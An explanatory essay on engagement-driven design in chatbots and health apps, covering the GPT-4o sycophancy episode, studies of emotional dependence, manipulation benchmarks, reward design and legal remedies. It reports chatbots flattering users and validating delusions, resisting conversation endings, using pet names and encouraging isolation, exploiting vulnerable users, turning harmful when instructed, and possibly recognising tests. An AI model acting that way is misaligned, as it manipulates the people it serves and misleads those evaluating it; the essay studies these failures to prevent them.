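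OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and several other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Williams and colleagues had already produced a similar failure with simulated users.

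The new model did well on OpenAI's standard pre-release tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". On Sunday 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

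According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, *The New York Times* later found that a version known internally as "HH" won the A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management released it anyway. By then, daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

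The two accounts are compatible, since OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure. Together they suggest that OpenAI optimised for users' reactions twice, first by training on their ratings and then by releasing the version they returned to more often. Removing the ratings from training would have addressed only the first. If a company tries enough versions and always releases the one with the best return rate, it will tend to select flattery whenever flattery brings people back, regardless of how it trained those versions.

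The rollback didn't solve the whole problem either, because the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the first warning signs came that month, a month before the update. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders were receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe.

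The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from case reports how many of these people would have become ill anyway, or how common such crises are among hundreds of millions of users. But the cases show a weakness in the return rate, the measure OpenAI was using. Fifty people are too few to change it visibly, and a user with delusions may well come back more often than before.

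### Return visits and subscriptions

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It adds that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return each day, week or month, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to.

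Giving up time spent as a measure of success is an improvement, because rewarding a model for minutes would encourage slow, rambling answers. Rewarding return visits avoids that problem, but HH had done well on return visits only four months earlier. People come back to a chatbot because it solved their problem, because it agreed with them, or because they now find it hard to manage without it, and all three look the same in the log. OpenAI does say in the statement that it had changed how it used feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

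In the statement, OpenAI also argues that "our goals are aligned with yours", since people whom ChatGPT helps will want to keep subscribing. This is partly right. As with a health app, a subscriber's fee doesn't rise with use, so OpenAI gains nothing directly from keeping her up late. If she uses ChatGPT to write software and the software doesn't run, she will probably cancel.

The argument that subscriptions reward companies for helping people is much weaker when someone wants comfort. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT every evening whether he was right to break off contact with his brother. He can't check the answer the way a programmer can check code, and a flattering answer may seem more helpful to him. He may no longer need the subscription if he makes up with his brother or finds a good therapist, but he will keep paying if he comes to rely on ChatGPT's reassurance. The company therefore earns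 money from people who depend on its product as well as from people who benefit from it.

OpenAI's later conduct also suggests that it still cared about use for its own sake. In October 2025, two months after the statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to The Decoder's summary. GPT-5, the newer and safer model, wasn't connecting with people emotionally, and the company wanted to raise its daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that users had missed and asked for. Their request was a fair reason to provide it, but the target didn't measure whether ChatGPT helped people.

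### Advertisements below the answer

Since then, OpenAI has added advertising, a source of income that depends more directly on use. Before the ads began, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) promised that ads would not influence answers, that advertisers would not see conversations, and that the company would not optimise for time spent. In February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to adults in the United States on its free and cheapest plans. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion and more than a billion people were using ChatGPT each week.

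OpenAI labels the ads and places them apart from the answer, whereas Practice Fusion's pain alert hid the sponsor's interest inside what looked like medical guidance. In most campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or aim for results such as sales. OpenAI therefore earns nothing extra when a user lingers over one answer, but each new conversation is another chance to show an ad. The promise about time spent doesn't remove this incentive to have people return, and neither does the promise about answers, which covers only advertisers' influence.

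Advertising can still be defended because it pays for free access, and people who can't afford a subscription may have the fewest alternatives. Users can also pay to avoid ads, or turn them off on the free plan in exchange for fewer messages a day.

OpenAI has loosened its rules on ads in conversations about health. When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April, OpenAI stopped blocking ads by default where people were seeking medical advice. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, still excludes conversations about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend, and conversations that reveal serious distress, grief or loneliness. It also excludes "unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT". In other conversations, approved US advertisers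 may promote products such as supplements, medical tests and health insurance, so someone comparing blood-pressure monitors might see an ad.

In July, the marketing firm SE Ranking entered thousands of commercial queries into ChatGPT and found ads on 28.69% of those about healthcare. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) rightly warns against treating this as a failure of OpenAI's ad rules, because the firm tested shopping queries, not personal conversations. Whether the rules protect vulnerable people depends on how well OpenAI's software recognises them. Someone who writes that she can't cope is easy to identify, but the software may miss someone who asks about sleeping aids at 2 a.m. every night without saying why.

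Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has decided not to show ads in it. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would create an incentive to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, and that neither necessarily reflects real help. This directly contradicts OpenAI's view of return visits. Anthropic still faces the problem without ads, since it also sells subscriptions and has its own reasons to want people to stay. At the other end of the range, Meta has openly described how it trained successive versions of its AI characters to increase engagement.

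### When an assistant becomes a confidant

People can become attached to general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. In *Engagement-Optimized Care*, Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied 18 American adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for emotional support at least once a week. They interviewed all 18 at the start. Over the following months, some participants kept diaries for four weeks, joined group discussions or gave a final interview.

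Most started with practical tasks such as drafting emails, and moved on to their relationships and worries without really noticing. One realised this only when she wondered why a conversation had upset her so much. Many had practical reasons to continue. Some had lost their insurance or couldn't afford a therapist at $200 a session, and others didn't want to wear out their friends with complaints. They valued being able to talk at any hour without feeling judged, and some said it helped them put their feelings into words.

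Several users found the conversations hard to end. Sessions in the diaries lasted from 15 minutes to four hours. One user complained that the chatbot "won't let you have the last word". Another told it to stop asking questions, and it replied that it wouldn't bother her. One woman said that the constant questions made her "spiral worse" until a human therapist resolved the matter. A man who had built a romantic partner in ChatGPT felt something like withdrawal when he used it less.

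These users recognised the flattery, which they called "glazing", and many had written standing instructions telling the chatbot not to do it. They found that it soon started again, and that correcting it was hardest when they were upset. One participant used companion apps less after reading about how they manipulate users who say goodbye, so knowing about a tactic can help some people resist it.

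Vecchione and colleagues conclude that continued use doesn't show that people accept the risks. They compare it to a constrained choice, made by people whose other options cost too much or don't exist. This argument is persuasive, and it is a reason not to treat return visits as evidence of benefit, because someone with nowhere else to go will return to a poor source of support. It is also a reason not to simply make chatbots colder, since those users would then lose the help they do get. The man with the romantic chatbot partner said OpenAI had "lobotomized" her when it withdrew the model he was used to.

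The study is less convincing about why chatbots ask endless questions. Vecchione and colleagues, like several participants, attribute the questions to design for engagement, but interviews can't show what a model was trained for. A model might also end with a question because its trainers thought offering more help was useful. Meta's chatbot asked fewer such questions after it was trained on users' heart reactions, so training on reactions doesn't always produce this habit. The study also can't show how common any of these experiences are, because its participants were 18 volunteers who already used chatbots for support.

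### Loneliness and dependence

Larger studies can show more about how common the problems are, but they can't easily show what causes them. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes two studies published in March 2025. In the first, software classified nearly 40 million interactions with ChatGPT by their emotional content, and researchers compared the results with user surveys. Emotional conversations were rare. Even among heavy users of the voice feature, only a small group had them often, and that group was more likely to call ChatGPT a friend.

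The second study was a randomised trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers varied features such as whether it wrote or spoke, and how engaging its voice was. A more engaging voice did not leave people worse off than a neutral voice or text, and this is evidence about cause because the researchers controlled the voice. A better-known finding is that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. But participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the results can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

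Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's safety researchers took one practical idea from this work: suggesting a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed to act on, and the idea lapsed for months. OpenAI introduced the reminders in August, after reports that some users had been badly affected. The colleagues were right that the study didn't prove harm, but suggesting a break inconveniences users so little that it hardly needed proof.

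Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Both times they asked how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for company and how much they confided in them. People who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were more likely to be using them for company a year later, even allowing for their original reasons for using them. At the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots had lower well-being than their first answers would have predicted, and spent less time with other people in person.

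Zhang and colleagues think that chatbots take the place of human company and that this mainly explains the lower well-being. But they asked about time with other people only in the second survey, and use at the first survey did not directly predict well-being at the second. The main links are between things measured at the same time, so causation could run the other way. Someone whose relationship ended during the year might see fewer people, feel worse and turn to a chatbot for all those reasons.

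In their figures, spending less time with people also plays a smaller role than "mainly" suggests. When intensity of use was one standard deviation higher, well-being was about 0.02 standard deviations lower because of less time with people, and 0.06 lower for other reasons. Zhang and colleagues discount the second figure because it narrowly missed statistical significance, but it is three times the size of the first, though both are small. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants had also dropped out, mostly because they had left the survey platform, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for those losses.

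Other research has found that companions relieve loneliness. De Freitas, who led the study of goodbyes, also found this with other colleagues, and attributes it mainly to people feeling heard. In one of their studies, participants talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The randomised Flourish trial provides evidence that using the app caused a small benefit for loneliness, but Flourish is also the app that lets people leave when they say goodbye.

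These results may be compatible, because the studies that found relief lasted for weeks, while Zhang and colleagues looked at people, many of whom had used companions for more than a year. Chatting with a companion may ease loneliness in the short term but still leave a person with fewer friends after a year. Researchers could test this by asking a random half of a companion app's regular users to cut down for several months, and recording how much time both halves then spend with other people.

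## Safeguards in design and measurement

A company that wants to avoid these problems can change what its software is rewarded for, measure long-term effects, give users more control, or tell them how it is trying to influence them. The reward matters most, because software that learns from engagement will tend to find ways to increase it that the other safeguards don't prevent.

### A reward with a cost and a cap

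A health app could choose its messages to maximise

expected health benefit − *c* × number of interruptions

on condition that, in every group of users, the messages raise the probability of serious harm by no more than *r*. Sending nothing is always an option.

The formula counts health, not app opens, so a streak warning that makes people lose sleep does not raise the software's score. The interruption penalty, *c*, discourages messages that do almost no good, and the cap, *r*, protects small groups whose losses would not show up in an average.

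In the sleep-app example, suppose each interruption counts as two lost minutes of sleep (*c* = 2). The wind-down reminder then scores 6 − 2 = 4, the streak warning scores −4 − 2 = −6, and silence scores 0, so the software sends the reminder. On a night when the reminder's predicted gain is only one minute, it sends nothing. The message that made 2% of users lose an hour's sleep had an average gain of 0.76 minutes. If *c* were half a minute, that message would score above zero, and only the cap would stop the software from sending it to the people it harms.

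The cap has to apply to the extra harm that messages cause, because people with severe insomnia may already have a total accident risk so high that no messaging policy could bring it below a strict limit. Sending no message adds no harm, so the software always has at least one permitted choice.

Clinicians and users would have to agree on the health outcome and on what counts as serious harm, with a much lower cap for suicide than for a few bad nights. If the app can't measure the outcome for everyone, the company can measure it in a sample and check whether the daily proxy predicts it. The company could set the penalty for interrupting users by asking them how much benefit a message must bring to justify the interruption.

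Health researchers already use rewards of roughly this kind. Oralytics, an app that encourages tooth-brushing, decides whether to send a message an hour before each of the user's two chosen brushing times. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) describes the app's reward for a trial of about 72 users over 70 days. The reward is intended to improve the health outcome without overburdening people.

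*Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change* (2023) simulates a walking app in which the burden of notifications grows quadratically. If burden is the square of the number received, the tenth message adds 19 times as much as the first. Software that always sent a message produced more steps than software that sent one only when the user was below her goal, but it received a lower reward. Because the researchers assumed the burden, the simulation illustrates the trade-off but does not show how much real people mind the notifications.

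In LowSalt4Life 2, Gonzalez and colleagues accepted that their reward might lead the software to send too few messages late in the trial, because people get used to messages and tire of them. Sending too few messages is usually safer than sending too many, but not for someone who forgets to take insulin.

A company could adopt the formula and still do harm. It could set *c* close to zero, count only hospital admissions as serious harm, or define groups so broadly that it overlooks the people at risk. It could also mistake a lack of evidence for safety. If it followed 3,000 members of a group and none came to serious harm, it could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000. If the group made up 2% of users, the company would need about 150,000 users to find 3,000 members. A small company would have to rely on clinical judgment about which messages are safe for that group.

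The company also has to find out who is vulnerable. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) includes among its possible measures for developers identifying vulnerable users from their behaviour over several sessions and giving them extra protection. But the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained used signs of vulnerability to select which users to encourage in harmful behaviour. The company therefore needs to keep the information it collects to protect people away from any system rewarded for engagement.

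### Following people for longer

Most of the trials of health nudges lasted only weeks, and many had no comparison group without the app. A company could fill this gap by randomly choosing a small share of users, sending them no nudges for a year, and comparing their health with everyone else's. This would reveal benefits that fade, prompts that only move a walk from five o'clock to noon, and harms that build up slowly. Aampe kept a comparison group for 11 months, so such groups are practical, though that one still received ordinary messages.

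Suppose nudges add six minutes of sleep a night and 5% of users receive none. On the same assumptions as in the earlier sleep example, the company would need sleep data from about 825 people without nudges and 15,700 with them to detect this effect. It would have to collect the data the same way from both groups, including from people who had deleted the app, or it might compare its most enthusiastic users with a more ordinary group. It should also fix the outcome and the length of the comparison in advance, so that it can't stop when the results look good.

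Some people in the comparison group might miss out on useful help. That would be hard to justify if the company knew its nudges worked over a year, but few companies know that.

Breaking the results down by group can reveal harm that the average hides, and a large harm takes fewer people to detect than a small benefit. If messages made 2% of users lose an hour's sleep a night, a company that knew which users to examine could detect the loss with fewer than 200 of them, from about 10,000 users in all. It should name the groups beforehand, because it could otherwise dismiss a real harm as a fluke. Among 20 groups in which nudges have no effect, one will on average appear to show an effect at the usual 5% significance threshold.

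Health data don't show whether people approve of how an app influenced them. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes following up with willing chatbot users days or weeks later and measuring things such as regret, clarity and progress towards their goals. The delay allows time for any bad results of flattering advice to appear.

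An app could do the same for its nudges, but the question would need to describe them: "In March we sent you 30 streak warnings, timed for when you were most likely to respond. Are you glad we did?" A general question such as "Are you enjoying the app?" would mostly measure satisfaction. The company would also need to ask people who had left, since they may be the least glad.

People's delayed judgments of a nudge can mislead even when they are honest. A man whose companion app has made him more attached to it may sincerely say he is glad it did. Software trained on these judgments might also learn to win people's approval without helping them, so it is safer to use the judgments only as a check on health outcomes. If a nudge lengthens people's sleep but most of them resent it, the company has a reason to change the nudge that would not appear in the sleep data or the app's log.

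### Control for the user

Letting users choose the goal addresses Kühler's objection that developers decide what health means. The walking simulation gave each user's preferences their own weights in the reward, so the software could pursue different goals for different people. For someone like the woman with an eating disorder, though, the cap on serious harm has to override the chosen goal. A company can also steer the choice by offering few options or setting a default that suits the company.

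A visible off switch and an easy exit protect users against pressure. If one tap silences all reminders, a user who is tired of them doesn't have to resist each one. A company can weaken the switch by splitting notifications into a dozen categories or warning that turning them off will end a streak. A chatbot needs a different kind of switch, because its nudges are in its replies. Developers would have to build in a setting that lasts, unlike the instructions against flattery that participants in Vecchione and colleagues' study gave their chatbots.

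Limits that people set on their own phone use may reduce screen time less than they hope. Vu and Tagliabue (2025), in *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, randomly assigned 22 young iPhone users either to track their screen time or to set limits on their phone use. After a week, the limits had not significantly reduced screen time among the 17 people who finished, although those with limits delayed sleep less often. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect, as its power calculation assumed 17 people in each condition and only 17 finished in total.

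Vu and Tagliabue based their study on an experiment by Zimmermann and Sobolev, in which turning the phone's screen grey reduced use immediately and substantially. Self-set limits had a smaller, more gradual effect, though participants had expected conscious self-regulation to work best, and tracking alone had no effect. Participants' well-being and academic performance did not immediately improve with the reduced screen time, so shorter use is only a proxy for benefit too.

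Break reminders are meant for the part of a session when only what Kleinberg and colleagues call the impulsive self wants to continue. Vu and Tagliabue describe two experiments with similar interruptions. In one, people's phones vibrated repeatedly once they exceeded a daily limit on Facebook. People used Facebook less, but the nudge frustrated many of them. In the other, a ten-second delay before publishing a Facebook post led many people to edit or discard it, but many also found the delay annoying.

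A useful pause may justify some annoyance, but a company can easily avoid the annoyance and keep the reminder by showing a large "Keep chatting" button beside a small link to leave. Software rewarded for keeping people chatting longer might even learn to show reminders when they are least likely to stop. In a support chatbot, a badly timed reminder could also feel like a rejection to someone in distress. To find out whether the reminders in ChatGPT help, OpenAI could withhold them from a random group and compare sleep or mood as well as session length.

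Designers could build some tools so that people eventually stop needing them. Alberts's *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* argues that apps should teach people to monitor themselves, rearrange their surroundings and find other support, and then gradually do less. A language app, for example, could suggest films and groups of speakers instead of awarding more gold stars. An earlier review by Alberts and colleagues of 15 papers on motivation in behaviour-change technology found that 11 relied on making the app itself enjoyable rather than helping people value the behaviour.

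Under Alberts's approach, falling use can mean success, but it can also mean that people gave up. A company could count everyone who left as a success unless it checked whether they still slept well or drank less months later. It could test its programme by gradually withdrawing support from a random half of willing users. Alberts suggests subscriptions with a planned graduation phase, but acknowledges that companies usually depend on continued use. Independence also does not suit every purpose, since a patient on lifelong medication may always need reminders.

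### Announcing the nudge

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein borrow a publicity test from the philosopher John Rawls: a government should not adopt a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its citizens. The same test works for companies. The makers of the drinking app could probably defend a reminder that users had asked for, but they would find it harder to publish this explanation: "We send this warning because people worried about losing a streak open the app more often."

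The test targets hidden influence, but a company that applies it privately can always assume the public would approve. Publishing the details of the nudge is more demanding. When software has learned how to nudge, the company may not know why it chose a particular message for a particular person, but the company can still publish the reward, the available messages and the information used to choose between them.

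Experiments with defaults suggest that nudges can still work when people know about them, contrary to some designers' fears. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document about the care they would want if they were too ill to decide. The form had a default answer. The researchers told people about the default either before or after they filled in the form, and let those told afterwards revise their answers. The default still influenced what people chose. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found that a default contribution to climate protection also kept its effect when they told participants about its possible influence or its purpose.

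These results undermine the excuse that a helpful default has to be secret. They are weaker evidence about apps, because each participant made a single decision and no software had learned what worked on them. A default can still save effort or suggest a recommendation when people know about it. A chatbot's plea such as "I'll be hurt if you leave" depends much more on the user forgetting that they are talking to a chatbot. If a label made that plea fail, that would be a reason to use the label.

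The safeguards Prégent and Grinbaum suggest include telling users when a system's output is meant to influence them, reminding them at intervals that they are talking to an AI system, and collecting complaints about manipulation. They tried out their training materials in 11 sessions but didn't test whether the safeguards protect users. Users may stop noticing a label that appears under every message, and a company may use the label to shift responsibility onto them.

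### Testing chatbots for manipulation

Developers can test a chatbot before release by giving it situations that might lead it to manipulate someone. In most such tests, a second language model scores the replies. Testing is much faster than waiting for evidence of harm to users, but the results depend on which behaviours the researchers test for and how they try to elicit them.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to elicit six kinds of dark pattern. One kind, called user retention, covers attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is. It appeared in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, compared with 13% for sycophancy, another of the six. The rate for user retention ranged from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

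These models are now old, and the test didn't measure whether the replies made anyone stay. That matters because, in the experiments on goodbyes, clingy replies kept people talking but also made them want to quit. Kran and colleagues used three models as judges, which let them check for favouritism. Gemini rated replies from its own model family as less biased towards the developer's products than the other two judges did.

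HumaneBench, a benchmark from the company Building Humane Technology, tests how easily instructions can undo a model's good behaviour. Rumage (2025) reports in *Are Chatbots Acting In Our Best Interest?* that its developers gave 15 models 800 scenarios and judged the replies by eight principles, including respect for users' attention, healthy relationships and long-term well-being. In one scenario, a teenager asks whether to skip meals to lose weight. The developers ran the scenarios with no special instructions, with instructions to follow the principles, and with instructions to disregard them.

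All 15 models behaved acceptably on most criteria by default. When told to disregard well-being, 10 became actively harmful, according to the news site ForkLog. Rumage reports that GPT-5, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 continued to behave well. Companies that build products on other developers' models can write such instructions themselves, so a model's good score without them doesn't guarantee that a companion app using it will be safe.

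*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) combines criteria from 26 benchmarks, including HumaneBench. In its latest results, ten models had 48,540 conversations of up to six exchanges with simulated teenagers and adults. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but avoided the undesirable behaviour in only 53.1% of the others. Rates of avoiding undesirable behaviour ranged from 29.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash to 68.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a much wider range than for showing desired behaviour.

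On the HumaneBench criteria, the models showed good behaviour in 64.4% of conversations and avoided bad behaviour in 34.0%. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues adapted the criteria for longer conversations in which the simulated user deliberately pushed the model towards failure, so these results don't necessarily mean that models have become worse since 2025.

Among retention tactics, the models did worst at avoiding messages that may invite the user to return or keep talking. They avoided these in only one of 60 conversations (1.7%), which covered three scenarios, two age groups and ten models. This low rate suggests either that the habit is nearly universal or that the criterion also counts ordinary offers of further help. Two other behaviours are harder to excuse as ordinary helpfulness. The models avoided pet names and endearments in 13.3% of the relevant conversations, and responses that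 could encourage social isolation in 23.3%.

An average can hide specific problems, as the results by age show. Overall, models avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with teenagers than with adults. But they gave emotional support without encouraging dependence 20 percentage points less often, and they more often claimed to have thoughts or feelings about the user. Age alone may not explain these differences, since the researchers also adapted the scenarios.

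Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked the automated judge against human experts, and it agreed with the majority in 83.3% of cases. Experts also assessed whether the conversations tested what they were supposed to, which agreement with the judge doesn't establish. Of 33 assessments, 20 were favourable, 10 uncertain and 3 unfavourable. The researchers warn that their failure rates don't show how often these behaviours occur in ordinary use, and that models may have recognised the tests.

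Developers could use such benchmarks to find bad behaviour early. But if they train a model until it passes, the model may learn to replace the listed phrases with others that have the same effect. Relying on an automated judge can also mislead developers. Meta's version 12 did unusually well with a model that predicted engagement, then did worse with users. Independent testers could keep some scenarios secret, and developers could check whether models with better scores are better for people months later.

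### Training for outcomes weeks away

Two 2026 papers propose making those later effects part of training. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, use "alignment myopia" to mean training chatbots on immediate preferences with too little attention to later consequences. They cite a year-long study in which using AI first made cancer specialists more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. An immediate rating would have captured the productivity gain but not the loss of expertise.

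Developers of recommendation systems who found that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests began to optimise for "long-term value", but they usually measured it by long-term retention. Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, conclude that extending the period doesn't help if the developer still measures use. They want training to draw on whole conversations and on effects over months and years, and to balance immediate usefulness against thinking skills, relationships, emotional health and agency.

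Anderson and colleagues propose, more narrowly, that providers offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being. Users could choose a "concierge" that carries out requests, a "collaborator" that thinks with them or a "coach" that challenges them. They could overrule the AI's objections or switch modes.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but repeating it for weeks could delay an honest look at the relationship. They suggest three ways to train a chatbot to take this into account, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to reward features of a single reply that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The second is to train a separate model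 to predict, partway through a conversation, how things will turn out. The third is to collect people's later outcomes and train the chatbot to prefer whole conversations that led to less regret.

The prediction method gives the chatbot credit when the predicted outcome improves. If a reply raises the prediction from 4 to 6, it earns 2 points, and if the next reply lowers it to 5, that reply loses 1. The conversation's points add up to the final prediction minus the first, so the chatbot can't earn extra by repeatedly upsetting and comforting the user. But Anderson and colleagues stress that the method only helps divide credit among replies. Someone still has to choose the right outcome, and the prediction is another proxy that may fail once a chatbot learns to raise it.

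One objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy to train on, because people's lives change for many reasons besides a chatbot and many people ignore follow-up questions. Denton and colleagues accept that diary studies and surveys that follow the same people are hard to scale, and that researchers struggle to trace an outcome to a particular model behaviour. They call for new ways to turn such evidence into training objectives, but don't yet have a method. Anderson and colleagues reply that engagement also shapes long-term outcomes, without anyone checking how. They would use follow-ups to evaluate models first, and to train models only once researchers had validated the follow-ups.

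That order makes sense because comparing two versions of a chatbot is much easier than grading each reply. A company could randomly give two groups different versions and compare average regret or loneliness after three months, without needing to know which sentence caused the difference. Such a test might have revealed a problem with the flattering version of ChatGPT that scored higher on return visits. It would also delay releases, which companies in a competitive market will be reluctant to accept.

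Critics also object that follow-ups would need intrusive information about people's lives. Anderson and colleagues answer that participation should be voluntary and that companies should collect as little as possible. Both measures reduce the risk to privacy, but voluntary participation makes the data less representative, because people who agree to answer may differ from those who refuse. Asking a random sample a few anonymous questions would be less intrusive than continuously tracking everyone's mood, and would probably be enough to compare versions.

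The other main objection is that training for well-being is paternalistic, because the developer has to decide what a good life involves. Denton and colleagues don't want to replace people's immediate preferences with a single fixed idea of welfare. They say developers must state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and according to which values, though this leaves open who should decide when people disagree. Anderson and colleagues would let users choose the chatbot's mode and ignore any pushback, which the chatbot would briefly explain by referring to the user's own goals or the evidence. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people, and want outsiders to be able to audit them.

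Letting users opt in to a well-being mode works well for someone who knowingly wants a coach. It does less for people who most need to hear disagreement, since they may prefer the version that tells them they are right. Making the well-being mode the default would reach more of these people, but it would also bring back much of the paternalism that the opt-in design was meant to avoid. A company could reduce this conflict by removing the worst engagement tactics from every mode, because all users are entitled to end a conversation without being manipulated into staying.

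## Duties, law and outside oversight

A company can adopt safeguards voluntarily and drop them when revenue falls. One way to make them last would be to impose a legal duty of loyalty on companies that use people's data to steer them, like the duty doctors and trustees owe to those who depend on them. Such a duty allows a surgeon to earn a good living from her patients, but not to recommend an operation because she needs the fee.

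### A duty of loyalty

The legal scholar Jack Balkin developed this idea in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). A fiduciary, such as a lawyer, is legally required to act in the interests of a person who relies on them. Clients have to tell their lawyer things that could hurt them, and usually can't judge whether the advice they get is good. Balkin thinks users are in much the same position with large online companies, which know a lot about them, reveal little about themselves and invite their trust.

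Balkin would ask less of these companies than of doctors. They could still sell advertising, but could not win people's trust and then use what they learned about those people against them. For example, a map app could show adverts, but could not label a route the best because a restaurant on the way had paid for the traffic.

In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose forbidding companies from designing tools or processing data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust them. Such a rule could cover the drinking app's streak warning even if the company never shared its user's data.

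A "best interests" standard brings back the disputes about what is good for people, but courts have judged trustees for centuries without a theory of the good life, mainly by looking for conflicts of interest. A judge could ask whether the company rewarded its software for opens, and whether it ever checked how the warnings affected the people who received them, without having to decide how much sleep the app's user needs.

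In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen object that company directors already owe duties to shareholders. If the share price depends on keeping people on the site, directors can't be loyal to both shareholders and users. Khan and Pozen also worry that calling dominant companies fiduciaries would make them look respectable and distract lawmakers from reducing their power.

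Balkin's supporters can answer the first point, because directors must obey the law, such as factory safety rules, even when it costs shareholders money. A statute could require companies to put users first, but then much of the business of selling attention would have to change. If lawmakers are unwilling to require that change, the duty may amount to little more than a ban on outright betrayal. The conflict is milder for a subscription health app, which can make money without taking up much of its users' time.

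### Manipulation and power

In his 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein defends a legal right not to be manipulated, which would apply whether or not anyone had placed trust in the company. It would also be less demanding than a duty of loyalty, since a company can leave people alone without serving their interests. In an earlier paper, *Manipulation As Theft*, Sunstein compared some manipulators to thieves, who take people's money or time without their real consent. Because a general ban might be vague and cover too much, he suggested starting with particular practices. This seems wise, given how much philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

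In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2022), Claire Benn and Seth Lazar argue that objections based on privacy, exploitation and manipulation are each stronger when directed at the whole system than at individual acts. One targeted message rarely overpowers anyone, but a few companies can shift the behaviour of entire populations, who have not authorised this power and cannot hold the companies to account. *Breaking the extractive digital business model*, by the European digital rights group EDRi, similarly treats manipulative design as central to how online services make money.

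On this view, even well-meant influence needs some form of public authority behind it, so it isn't enough to show that a nudge helps people or to label it honestly. That is persuasive for a chatbot with a billion weekly users, but less so for a small drinking app whose users can leave without losing much. The structural argument is also little help to a court deciding one person's complaint. It better supports audits, access to company data and a public say in what the largest systems optimise for.

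### European law

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. According to Paul Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, the ban applies only if the system aims to materially distort behaviour, or has that effect, and significant harm is reasonably likely. The technique must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.

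Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, even if they use no manipulative technique. Like the ban on manipulative techniques in Article 5(1)(a), it applies only where the system materially distorts behaviour and significant harm is likely. A company that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

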